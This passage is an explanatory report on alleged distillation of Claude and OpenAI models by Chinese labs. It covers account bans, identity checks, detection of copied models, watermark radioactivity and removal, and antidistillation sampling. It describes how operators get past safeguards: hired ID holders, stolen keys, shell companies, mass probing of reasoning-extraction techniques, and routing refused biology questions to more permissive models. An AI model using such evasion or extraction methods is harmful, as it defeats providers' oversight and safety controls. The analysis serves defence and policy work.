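The Commerce Ministry also accused the United States of having "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The ITPro article gives no examples. Many Chinese models have public weights and licences that allow wide use, so an American company could distil one without using false accounts. To show a double standard, the ministry would have to name a case in which an American company broke a Chinese developer's rules.

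The companies have said much less. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond when AP asked about the advisory.

The companies' silence is poor evidence of guilt. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. A lawyer would probably advise even an innocent company to say little. The companies also have few details to dispute. Xian could answer the claim about Fable only because US officials had named a model with a known release date. Nobody has published the names,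 addresses or payment details behind the 5,000 accounts, so Alibaba can't easily show that it had no connection with them.

### Whether to publish more

Providers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. If Anthropic announced that it had identified Moonshot's staff from folder names, proxy operators would start removing those names, and Anthropic would lose a clue that had worked for months. Publishing the requests could expose users a second time, including those whose passwords and company documents Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed on. Anthropic also can't be certain about every individual, and an engineer it named by mistake would suffer personally.

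Those reasons apply less to evidence that has already lost its value. In the same September report, Anthropic published the web domains, a network address and the app names of the Chinese studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles. It published nothing similar for the distillation cases, although it had banned many of the accounts involved, so their operators already knew it had found them. In February it had said it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it mostly gave its conclusions and named the general types of evidence behind them.

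Outsiders need more than that now that governments may impose sanctions based on these attributions. A mistake could also harm customers who build products on the accused companies' models. But even a long list of network addresses wouldn't settle much, because the addresses belong to proxies and only the provider can see which requests came through them. Someone outside the provider would have to examine the requests in confidence and have the power to publish a verdict the provider dislikes.

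Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies could disclose some useful facts while giving almost nothing away. Anthropic could state how many of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges it attributed from their content and how many only from the account they came through. OpenAI could state how many of its 15,000 users belong to the core cluster. The agencies could correct their dates and specify which versions of R1 and V3 they mean. None of this would help an operator to hide, because it would show how much of the traffic the investigators could trace but not how they traced it.

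## Identity checks and account bans

A provider that suspects an account is being used to resell access can ask the owner for identification, close the account, or do both. Identity checks make accounts more expensive to replace, and bans reduce how long each one can be used, so both raise what an operator pays for each exchange it collects.

### What an identity check establishes

Suppose a proxy service pays a student in Manila to open a Claude account. She passes the identity check with her own passport and a selfie. The provider has correctly verified who opened the account, but it doesn't know that the proxy has her password, that 40 programmers in China send requests through the account, or that the proxy keeps the answers.

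A provider can check a customer's identity at signup, before it has any evidence of how they will behave. It can also wait for signs of abuse, which spares most honest customers the check but lets an abusive account send requests in the meantime. If the customer is a business, the provider can check the company and, ideally, its owners.

Anthropic began asking some consumer customers for ID in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires individuals to provide a physical government ID with a photo, and they may also have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may ask for verification when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. Its September report says its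 systems can also require verification when they detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that the company had already tightened checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts by February.

OpenAI uses verification mainly to decide who gets certain models and features. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a business may have to supply official documents and a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with government records. An individual needs a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI customers who fail verification can keep the access they already have, whereas Anthropic bans customers who fail a check it requested because of suspected abuse. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*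 says that OpenAI also occasionally asks for ID to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services at all.

A forum user's *FAQ* on OpenAI's API, which covers models such as GPT-5 and o3, lists reasoning summaries among the features that unverified organisations couldn't use. Withholding these summaries makes the identity check somewhat useful against distillation even if OpenAI never bans anyone.

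Google normally requires a billing account for paid use of its Gemini API, so it at least has payment details, and its terms limit use to available regions. A proxy operator can get past both requirements with a working card and a server in an available region, such as Singapore.

### How checks fail

The student in Manila didn't forge anything, so better forgery detection wouldn't have stopped her. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* says the trade may exploit people who provide biometric data. These people may be needed only briefly. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that verification typically takes under five minutes.

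Limiting how often one person can verify makes it harder to run many verified accounts. When OpenAI introduced its check in April 2025, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI now lets an individual verify only one account or organisation. An operator verifying 3,500 organisations in a year, about the number of accounts Alibaba allegedly used at its peak, would have needed roughly 875 people under the old rule and would need 3,500 under the new one.

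Someone using a stolen API key avoids the identity check because the key's owner has already passed it. In a data theft and extortion case that Anthropic described in September, criminals used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Asking that company for its registration number again would only have confirmed that it was real.

A software company in Singapore could pass a business check with genuine documents and then sell its access to others. To apply its rule on majority ownership by companies in unsupported regions, Anthropic needs to know who the shareholders are, but the documents listed on its help page don't include a shareholder list. A registration number may help Anthropic look up the direct owner, but that owner can be another company. MiniMax allegedly ran its proxy through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

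When a request comes through a cloud platform or routing service, the provider may know which service sent it but not which user wrote it. Anthropic found a service that provided language models to dozens of life-sciences researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The service sent the researchers' requests through American infrastructure and used a partner with a zero-retention arrangement, which hid the requests' content. A passport check on the account holder would not have identified any of the researchers.

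A provider could ask platforms to attach a stable, anonymous label to each end user. It could then block one person without learning their name or cutting off the whole platform. But the platform would assign the labels, so a dishonest platform could give a banned user a new one.

### The price of a ban

If a replacement account costs *R* and an account delivers *n* exchanges before the provider bans it, the operator's replacement cost per exchange is

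$$c = \frac{R}{n}$$

The operator pays this on top of the cost of the tokens. Identity checks raise *R*, and faster bans lower *n*. Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 exchanges a day at the campaign's peak, which gives realistic values of *n*. The account prices in the table are invented, and the higher one allows for hiring a person to pass an ID check.

| Time before the ban | Exchanges per account | Cost per exchange at $5 an account | Cost per exchange at $30 an account |
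|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 72 | 7 cents | 42 cents |
| 1 day | 860 | 0.6 cents | 3.5 cents |
| 30 days | 25,800 | 0.02 cents | 0.12 cents |

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. If every ban came that quickly, resellers would struggle to offer a discount. At hypothetical prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, an exchange with 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs 7.5 cents. Replacing even the cheaper accounts would cost the operator almost that much per exchange.

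But "sometimes" allows for many slower bans, which matter more than the fast ones. Suppose nine accounts in ten last two hours and the tenth lasts 30 days. The average account delivers about 2,640 exchanges, and the replacement cost at $5 an account falls from 7 cents to 0.19 cents per exchange. The long-lived accounts supply almost 98% of the exchanges, so the provider would gain far more from finding them sooner than from banning the other nine in one hour instead of two.

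Operators can make each account less conspicuous by spreading requests over more accounts, but this raises the cost per request unless a proxy fills the same accounts with other customers' work. Moonshot allegedly relayed about 56 requests per account over ten days. If the accounts carried nothing else, replacing them all at $5 each would cost 9 cents per request. Zhipu rotated through only 273 accounts over ten days. If those carried all the exchanges that went through its cleaning program, each carried about 2,800, and replacing them at the same price would cost 0.18 cents per exchange.

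The Tribune reports that Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers. A cap limits how many exchanges an operator can collect if the ban comes late. With a cap of 100 exchanges a day, an account that survived for 30 days would deliver 3,000 exchanges instead of 25,800.

An operator whose account is banned can also lose the subscription fee. A $200 subscription that lasts two hours works out at about $2.80 per exchange, although an operator who paid with a stolen card loses little of its own money. Anthropic says that where encrypted reasoning is bound to an account, a ban also makes it harder for distillers to move harvested transcripts to a new account. Accounts in the same cloud organisation can use each other's encrypted reasoning blocks, so banning one account may not prevent their reuse. Distillers also keep any reasoning they extracted before the ban.

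Quick bans are less effective against experiments. Anthropic says one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the few successful ones in a larger campaign. Even if each account were banned after two hours, the tests would use up only about 167 accounts, costing $835 at $5 each. The lab could keep using the successful techniques until Anthropic blocked them.

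There are also reasons to delay a ban. Anthropic says it tries to link proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together, because banning them one at a time is less effective. An early ban could alert the operator, who might then change whatever exposed the account. But at Alibaba's peak rate, each day of investigation would have allowed nearly 3 million more exchanges.

### Where operators go next

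After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of its accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. At $5 an account, replacing the first pool would have cost about $25,000, a negligible sum for a company that trains frontier models. If that pool had carried half of the campaign's 151 million exchanges, the replacement cost would be about 0.03 cents per exchange.

The service for life-sciences researchers also recovered quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried the requests. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks its developers were using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic chose this case for publication, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a ban can achieve little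 when other routes stay open.

Some operators switch models instead of accounts, as Zhipu allegedly did when it left Claude Fable for models with weaker safeguards. One of those, Opus 4.6, is an older Anthropic model, so products that a provider still sells can undermine its defences. The life-sciences service likewise sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Its developers wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

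OpenAI argues more generally that attackers go to the provider with the weakest defences. Zhipu's choice supports this, but distillers also care how good the model they copy is. Suppose Fable's answers would have improved Zhipu's model by ten points on some test, and the substitutes improved it by six. Fable's safeguards would then have reduced the gain by four points, not the ten that Anthropic could claim by looking only at Fable. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make this argument, since it has already paid for strong defences and would like its competitors to do the same.

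### Sharing information between companies

Providers can limit this kind of movement by warning each other. If Anthropic finds that 50 banned accounts used the same payment card, OpenAI could check its own customers for that card before the operator starts a campaign there. Anthropic says it told the affected AI companies and government authorities about the life-sciences service. It also gave other AI companies its findings about the Chinese studio that ran fake dating profiles, because the studio had used their models too. The Tribune reports that Anthropic wants model developers and cloud platforms to cooperate across the industry.

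Card numbers and email addresses soon become useless, because operators can replace them cheaply. Descriptions of an extraction technique may stay useful for longer, but they are weaker evidence that a particular person is behind an account. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If five companies automatically ban anyone on a common list, one company's error locks an honest customer out of all five. A safer system would treat a match as a reason to investigate. Competitors also need to avoid appearing to agree on which customers to refuse, because that could raise problems under competition law.

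### The White House memo and Congress

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing Chinese entities of industrial-scale distillation. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, officials planned to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at distillation, help them coordinate their response and work with them on best practices. The administration was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. These plans don't require providers to check their customers' identities. September's joint advisory offers the kind of practical guidance promised in the memo, but providers don't have to follow it.

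A week before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that Chinese users and companies had kept their access through proxies and resellers even after American providers tightened their controls. People had copied and modified two public repositories of relay software about 11,000 times. The top Taobao listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases. These figures suggest that the demand for resold access is too large for bans on a few pools to end it, but they don't measure distillation, since anybody can copy public code and many of the purchases were probably for ordinary use.

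The committee concluded that penalties were too weak because many offenders could treat them as "a tolerable cost of doing business". It recommended new legislation with higher civil and criminal penalties. Alibaba's hypothetical $25,000 loss is one such cost, and a criminal charge or trade restriction would be much harder to absorb. But these penalties depend on identifying the right organisation, and prosecutors can more easily reach an intermediary in the United States than a laboratory in Beijing.

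The same committee advanced a bill on the subject in April, according to Bahrad Sokhansanj in a commentary first published by Lawfare, but committee approval doesn't make it law. Sokhansanj argues that before restricting AI models further, policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat. The executive branch already has some powers, including the sanctions and Entity List restrictions that Treasury Secretary Bessent raised.

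### Costs for legitimate customers

Identity checks require honest customers to trust more companies with sensitive data. Anthropic uses a company named Persona, which holds the images of customers' IDs and faces. Anthropic says that it can view these images when necessary, for example during an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems or use them to train models. Gadget Review reports that Persona also collects templates of facial geometry, a form of biometric data. Customers can't replace their faces after a leak as they could a payment card. Posts on OpenAI's forum say that Persona also handles OpenAI's checks, so a single breach might affect customers of both providers.

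Checks may also exclude people who have followed the rules. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, had their accounts suspended after an identity check. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, Anthropic would be excluding people in a supported country because of their citizenship, which goes further than restricting where customers live or who owns a company.

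People in Hong Kong reported sudden bans from October 2, according to Astera's *Anthropic усилила контроль доступа к Claude через VPN*. They had used Claude for months through VPNs, which can disguise a user's location. Those who used a VPN to get round a regional restriction could have expected a ban, even if they had never trained a model on Claude's outputs.

OpenAI requires an ID from a country or territory it supports. A Chinese researcher in Berlin might therefore fail the check with a Chinese passport but pass with a German residence permit, which is an accepted type of document. It is uncertain whether the permit would pass, because OpenAI also says the ID must come from the government of "your country".

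Passing the check doesn't guarantee access. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer complained that OpenAI still refused access after Persona verified their documents on August 8, 2025. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it can't give further details about a decision. Customers may be able to retry or appeal, depending on the type of check. People who believe Anthropic wrongly banned them can submit an appeal form, which Anthropic's own staff review.

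These rules give a few companies considerable power over everyone who builds on their models. OpenAI may ask a business what it does or how it plans to use the service. A start-up with a competing product would then have to reveal its plans to a rival that can refuse it access. Anthropic argues that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, partly because a classifier can't reliably identify a researcher's intentions. Such programmes could let a university laboratory do useful work that a general safeguard would block. But an equally skilled independent scientist may find it harder to qualify, because Anthropic expects to rely partly on evidence about a user's institution.

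*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* argues that restrictions on models can fail to stop determined actors while harming legitimate developers and researchers. Alibaba's second pool and the life-sciences service support the first claim. The harm to legitimate customers is harder to measure, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says in its guidance how many people fail a check, refuse to take one or win an appeal. A small company whose product depends on Claude may lose its own customers before it wins an appeal.

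## What the finished model can reveal

After a developer has trained on harvested conversations, the provider can still look for traces of them in the finished model. Anyone can query the model through its API, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and read the probabilities it assigns to each token.

A model's resemblance to Claude means little until someone has checked how closely unconnected models resemble Claude. Its developer may also have picked up Claude's text without collecting it from Anthropic, for example from web pages where people post chatbot answers.

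### Calling itself Claude

In July 2026, users reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. Researchers can test for this by asking a model many times, in several languages, who made it. For comparison, they also need to ask models whose developers nobody suspects, and those models name the wrong developer surprisingly often.

*Just Ask* (2026) tested 41 models, of which 11 named the wrong developer. Four of those 11 named Anthropic, including one model from the American non-profit AllenAI and one from the French company Mistral. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that misstated their origin named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

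The wording of the question can also affect how a model identifies itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude it was, and it typically answered that it was Claude and that Anthropic had trained it. RTVI's *Китай тайно использует американский ИИ для обучения своих нейросетей* cites a February 2025 study in which Alibaba's Qwen called itself Claude in nearly a third of cases. RTVI doesn't report how the researchers phrased their questions, so it is hard to tell how unusual that rate was.

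A model can learn the wrong name from the web. *Some models don't identify with their official name* notes that almost all early assistants called themselves ChatGPT, because their training data contained little other evidence of what an AI assistant was. Web pages now contain many conversations in which the assistant is Claude.

A model can also learn to call itself by another model's name from writing style alone. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment that collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and deleted every example that mentioned a model or a lab. Open models fine-tuned on the rest often began to call themselves GPT or Claude anyway. A developer therefore can't reliably hide which model it trained on by filtering out names, but a model may also call itself Claude merely because it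 has learned to write like Claude. The same post notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese what model it is.

In *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim told several models "you are Claude" and measured whether their behaviour changed. According to a news story reposted on SoylentNews, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 normally gave uncensored answers to 17% of questions that are sensitive in China, and to 85% when it was told it was Claude. It also lied in 22% of cases instead of 63 to 69%, but other personas reduced its lying too, so that effect isn't specific to Claude. Kimi K3 accepted the name but hardly changed its behaviour. Berczi and Kim conclude that the models' weights contain Claude's idea of itself, but they call their findings "not proof of a distillation".

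After July 20, K3 no longer called itself Claude unprompted, perhaps because Moonshot had added an instruction giving its correct name. Some earlier users may have been talking to Claude itself, if Moonshot was relaying their requests to it as Anthropic alleges. To rule that out, a tester has to run the published weights instead of using Moonshot's service.

### Style and shared mistakes

Researchers can also compare how models write. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 19 small student models on answers from three known teacher models, then tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Counting shared phrases identified the teacher for every student of a Llama model, but for only a third of Qwen's students and none of GPT-OSS's.

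A more distinctive habit of OpenAI's o1 and o3 is their use of unusual typographic characters, which models trained on their text learn to predict. Rawat and colleagues measured how much harder o1's text was for a model to predict after they replaced those characters with plain codes. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four models trained on o1's text. It was 0.037 for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model they chose as a control because they did not expect it to have learned from o1. A difference as large as Gemma's would arise by chance about once in 20 billion tests, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't establish that Google trained Gemma on o1's answers.

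Shared mistakes may be better evidence than shared correct answers, since there are many more ways to be wrong. If Claude and a Chinese model both refer to the same nonexistent function in a software library, coincidence is unlikely, but both could have learned it from the same mistaken forum post. A tester can check by asking several unrelated models the same question. If the mistake came from the web, they should make it too.

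### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues' main method measures how a model has changed. They take a candidate teacher's answers and calculate how well the student predicts them, using the average loss per token, and then do the same with an earlier version of the student:

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

Suppose the student's loss is 0.9 on Claude's answers and 0.7 on GPT's (invented figures). The lower loss on GPT's answers could mean that GPT was the teacher, or only that its text is easier to predict. If the losses of the student's earlier version were 1.3 and 0.8, the student has improved by 0.4 on Claude's text and by only 0.1 on GPT's, which suggests that Claude was the teacher.

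With this method, the researchers identified the right teacher for all 19 students. They also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven published models whose developers had disclosed using it.

These results depend on the teacher being on the list. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) also considers a multiple-choice version of the problem, in which some candidate always comes first. Rawat and colleagues therefore required the top candidate to lead by a minimum margin. They then removed the true teacher from the list and set the margin without using any of that teacher's students. The test still named one of the remaining candidates as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Those students had all learned from another model, but not the one the test picked. A provider that examines a rival's model with an incomplete list could make the same mistake.

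The method also depends on the kind of text used. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they identified none of the seven models. Outsiders get only answers and summaries from Claude, so Anthropic has also made this kind of independent check harder by hiding the reasoning. Anthropic has the full traces and could run the test itself.

*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) proposes a test for models that outsiders can reach only through an API. Researchers train one stand-in model to copy the suspect's answers and another to copy the teacher's, then compare which internal components each stand-in uses for different subjects. But a stand-in can learn only what the answers contain, so a match between the stand-ins could have the same innocent explanations as a match between the answers.

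Rawat and colleagues' tests of models with unknown teachers show that a shared source can make the teacher hard to identify. OpenAI's o1 and an early version of Alibaba's QwQ ranked near the top of the candidates for DeepSeek-R1, which also had the typographic habit. That fits OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek, which Javaheri and colleagues say was later rebutted. OpenAI helped to fund Rawat and colleagues' research, and one of the paper's authors works there. But when the researchers tested OpenAI's own GPT-OSS, the top candidates were R1 and QwQ. They think it more likely that all these models are related to o1 than that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model, though they had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS to compare. They treat all these results as preliminary.

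### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can avoid much of this ambiguity by putting a secret pattern into its answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on such answers can inherit the pattern, an effect they called radioactivity.

For each new token, the teacher combines a secret key with the last few tokens and uses the result to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list. It then adds a fixed amount to the raw scores of the green tokens. In the earlier example, "She put the kettle on the", the next word was "stove" with probability 60%, "hob" with 30% and "shelf" with 10%. If "hob" and "shelf" are green and the teacher adds 1 to their scores, "hob" rises to 48% and "shelf" to 16%, while "stove" falls to 36%. The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader sees no pattern.

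A student that trains on enough of this text becomes more likely to produce "hob" after "on the". To test for that, the provider gives the student similar contexts and counts the green tokens it produces. With a quarter of the vocabulary on each green list, an unexposed model should produce about 2,500 green tokens in 10,000. A count of 2,700 is 4.6 standard deviations higher. The probability of a count at least that high arising by chance, called the p-value, is about two in a million.

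Sander and colleagues had a Llama-2 model write 100,000 instructions and answers. They then trained an older Llama model on datasets with different shares of watermarked text. The table gives the shares at which the p-value was below 1 in 100,000.

| What the provider has | Student's weights available | API access only |
|---|---|---|
| The text the student trained on | 1%, the smallest share tested | 1% |
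| Only similar text | 5% | About 10% |

The bottom row usually applies to a provider that faces thousands of proxy accounts, because the provider doesn't know which conversations reached the student. Access to the weights helps because the tester can feed the teacher's own text into the student and check the student's most likely token at every position. A second round of training on human-written text weakened the mark but did not erase it, raising the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

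Testers compare a model's score with the score calculated for a model never exposed to text watermarked with the key, and they can easily get this baseline wrong. If they count the same phrase repeatedly, or count tokens that the student has copied from a watermarked prompt, the test flags unexposed models. In Sander and colleagues' API test, the average p-value for an unexposed model was below 10⁻³⁰ until they removed such duplicates. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) adds that the bias has to apply to each token separately, because otherwise an unexposed model that writes like the teacher can score above chance.

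### Removing or strengthening the mark

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a developer can remove the teacher model's watermark from either the training text or the finished student model. One of their methods left the student about as capable as one that kept the watermark. One of the researchers worked at Zhipu and another was an intern there, so at least one of the accused companies has had this expertise since early 2025.

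They also found that some watermarks disappear without anyone removing them. The more preceding tokens determine the green list, the less often each combination appears in the student's training data, and the less of the watermark the student learns. With three preceding tokens, they could not detect the watermark in a million tokens of the student's text. They could not detect SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbots, even with two. Watermarks that use fewer preceding tokens survive training better, but a developer can work them out and remove them more easily. When a student learns from several watermarked teachers, their watermarks can interfere with each other.

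Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, tried to make the mark easier to inherit. Their method gives the largest boost to green tokens that a small stand-in for the student already considers likely. For a token *x*, the change in score is proportional to

$$\Delta(x) = q(x)\,\bigl(g(x) - G\bigr)$$

where *q* is the stand-in's probability, *g* is 1 for a green token and 0 otherwise, and *G* is the total probability of all green tokens. If the stand-in has the kettle probabilities above, "hob" gets three times the boost of "shelf", whereas the older method treats them alike. On school mathematics, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. That is a real improvement, but a provider that tested 100 innocent models at the 0.01 level could expect to accuse one of them.

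Xu and colleagues assume that a provider will mark only suspicious traffic, because marking reduces the quality of the answers. The student model trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and its mark weakens as the share of marked answers falls. If a proxy's customers send ordinary coding requests that no classifier flags, their stored conversations won't contain the mark.

### Altering answers to spoil the training

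Instead of marking suspicious answers, a provider can spoil them as training material with antidistillation sampling, the defence that Libon and colleagues tested. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, explain how it works. The provider takes a small stand-in for the student and makes a second copy that is slightly worse at some task, such as mathematics. At each step the teacher favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the original does:

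$$p_{\text{altered}}(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

Here Δ measures the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities for the token, *T* is the temperature and *λ* sets the strength. A student that trains on the altered text moves towards the worse copy. The formula still includes the teacher's own probability, so the teacher should avoid nonsensical tokens.

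The altered text left the student worse than if it had not trained on the teacher at all, while the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly. Savani and colleagues had to let the teacher's accuracy fall to 20% to do the same damage by making its choices more random. The student came from a different model family than the stand-in, so the provider doesn't need to know which model it is trying to harm.

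Accuracy is a poor measure of what the customer gets, though. At the 70% setting, the teacher's reasoning for one problem about a painter's sales begins with stray words such as "fiber" and "drinks" and a claim that the model can't help with sales calculations, but the teacher then gives the right answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch language in the middle of an English problem. It uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for this pattern, in which the final answer stays correct while the reasoning becomes hard to use, and argues that a defence has to keep the reasoning readable as well.

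Most of this research alters visible reasoning traces, which the leading American providers now hide. To spoil a coding log today, a provider would have to alter the code and explanations that the customer uses.

The alterations may not work for long either. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the two milder versions were almost as good as students of the unaltered teacher. These were very small models, but Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to accept.

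Another weakness of the advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI to alter the answers sent to suspected distillers is that distillers check the quality of what they receive, while most honest customers don't. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes altering only a few influential parts of a trace to make the changes harder for distillers to notice, but they would also be harder to notice for a customer whom the provider wrongly suspects.

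Silently altering a model's answers is hard to justify on the evidence of a traffic classifier alone. Suppose a company sends an overnight batch of 2,000 questions in a template that the provider's classifier always flags, and the model would normally answer 1,800 correctly. If the provider's alterations make a tenth of those correct answers wrong, the company receives 180 more wrong answers and can't tell which they are. If the provider had blocked the batch instead, the company would have known there was a problem by morning.

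### What a positive result leaves open

Suppose Anthropic watermarked Claude's answers and then found the watermark in a Qwen model, with a p-value of one in a billion. This result would reject the hypothesis, stated by Xu and colleagues, that the student model's choices are independent of the watermark's secret key. It would establish, almost beyond doubt, that text from Claude reached the Qwen model somehow. Alibaba might have extracted the text through false accounts, bought it from a reseller, downloaded one of the unsourced Claude datasets on Hugging Face, or scraped web pages that quote Claude.

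Anthropic could narrow down the source of the text by using a different watermark key for each suspected account pool. A match would identify the pool that received the text, but its operator might have sold it to several developers. A match also wouldn't establish a breach of contract, because a researcher who trains a sentiment classifier on reviews written by Claude, which Anthropic allows, would be using text with the same watermark.

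The strength of the signal is also a poor guide to how much the student gained. Rawat and colleagues could identify a student's teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples. When Sander and colleagues trained a student entirely on watermarked text, the test for the watermark gave a p-value of about 10⁻³², but the student's average score on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding was 15.7%, the same as before. Its score on a fifth test, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 28.4% to 31.0%. By contrast, Pan and colleagues' students kept what they had learned from the teacher after the watermark was gone.

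## Whether exchange counts show a training gain

Inferring a training gain from a count of exchanges requires seven claims, though people often treat the count as a measure of how much a Chinese model gained from Claude. In the table, N is the count and D is the developer that Anthropic names.

| Claim | What the count contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic received N extraction exchanges | Direct evidence, if Anthropic classified them correctly | The counting rule and its error rate |
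| D sent them | Nothing | Evidence from the accounts and the content |
| D kept the answers | Nothing | Storage records, or later requests that contain the saved text |
| The answers were usable and new to D | An upper limit | The number left after removing failures and repeats |
| D trained a model on them | Nothing | Training records, or a watermark in the model |
| The model improved | Nothing | Scores before and after, on tasks it had not seen |
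| It would have improved less without them | Nothing | The same model trained without them |

Even the first claim involves a judgement. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report as interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". This wording is more careful than that of Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which treats the same exchanges as successful extraction of Claude's reasoning and other abilities. The 16 million may include attempts that failed.

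A low count is also poor evidence of a small gain, because it leaves out campaigns the provider missed, requests to other companies' models and conversations bought from intermediaries. Anthropic published no count for SenseTime, which allegedly trained on conversation logs it had bought.

### The published counts

Anthropic published the figures for named developers in February and September 2026. The table also includes Google's campaign and the two days of requests that OpenAI counted in July.

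| Who sent the requests | Period | Count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot (February report) | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax (February report) | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Unnamed operators, to Gemini | Not given | Over 100,000 | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
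| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.64 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July | Over 12.1 million | 864,000 |
| Over 4,000 users, to OpenAI | 2 days, July | 16,000 | 8,000 |

The rates for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that Anthropic counted all 92 days from May to July. DeepSeek's July total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high.

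A daily average can hide large swings. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost twice its average. Zhipu sent over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June. If those ten days fall within the 17 in the table, Zhipu averaged about 300,000 exchanges a day during them and about 57,000 on the other seven. DeepSeek's July rate would come to 315 million exchanges over a year, but that projection would be far too high if the fortnight Anthropic reported on was unusually busy.

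The February counts can't be converted into rates. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be about 21,000 a day if it sent them over a week and about 800 a day if it sent them over six months.

The five September counts add up to about 190 million. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes this as five firms collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. But Anthropic watched each firm for only 14 to 92 days, so the sum is not a five-month total. Anthropic also wrote that it "observed" these exchanges, which is a weaker claim than saying the firms collected them.

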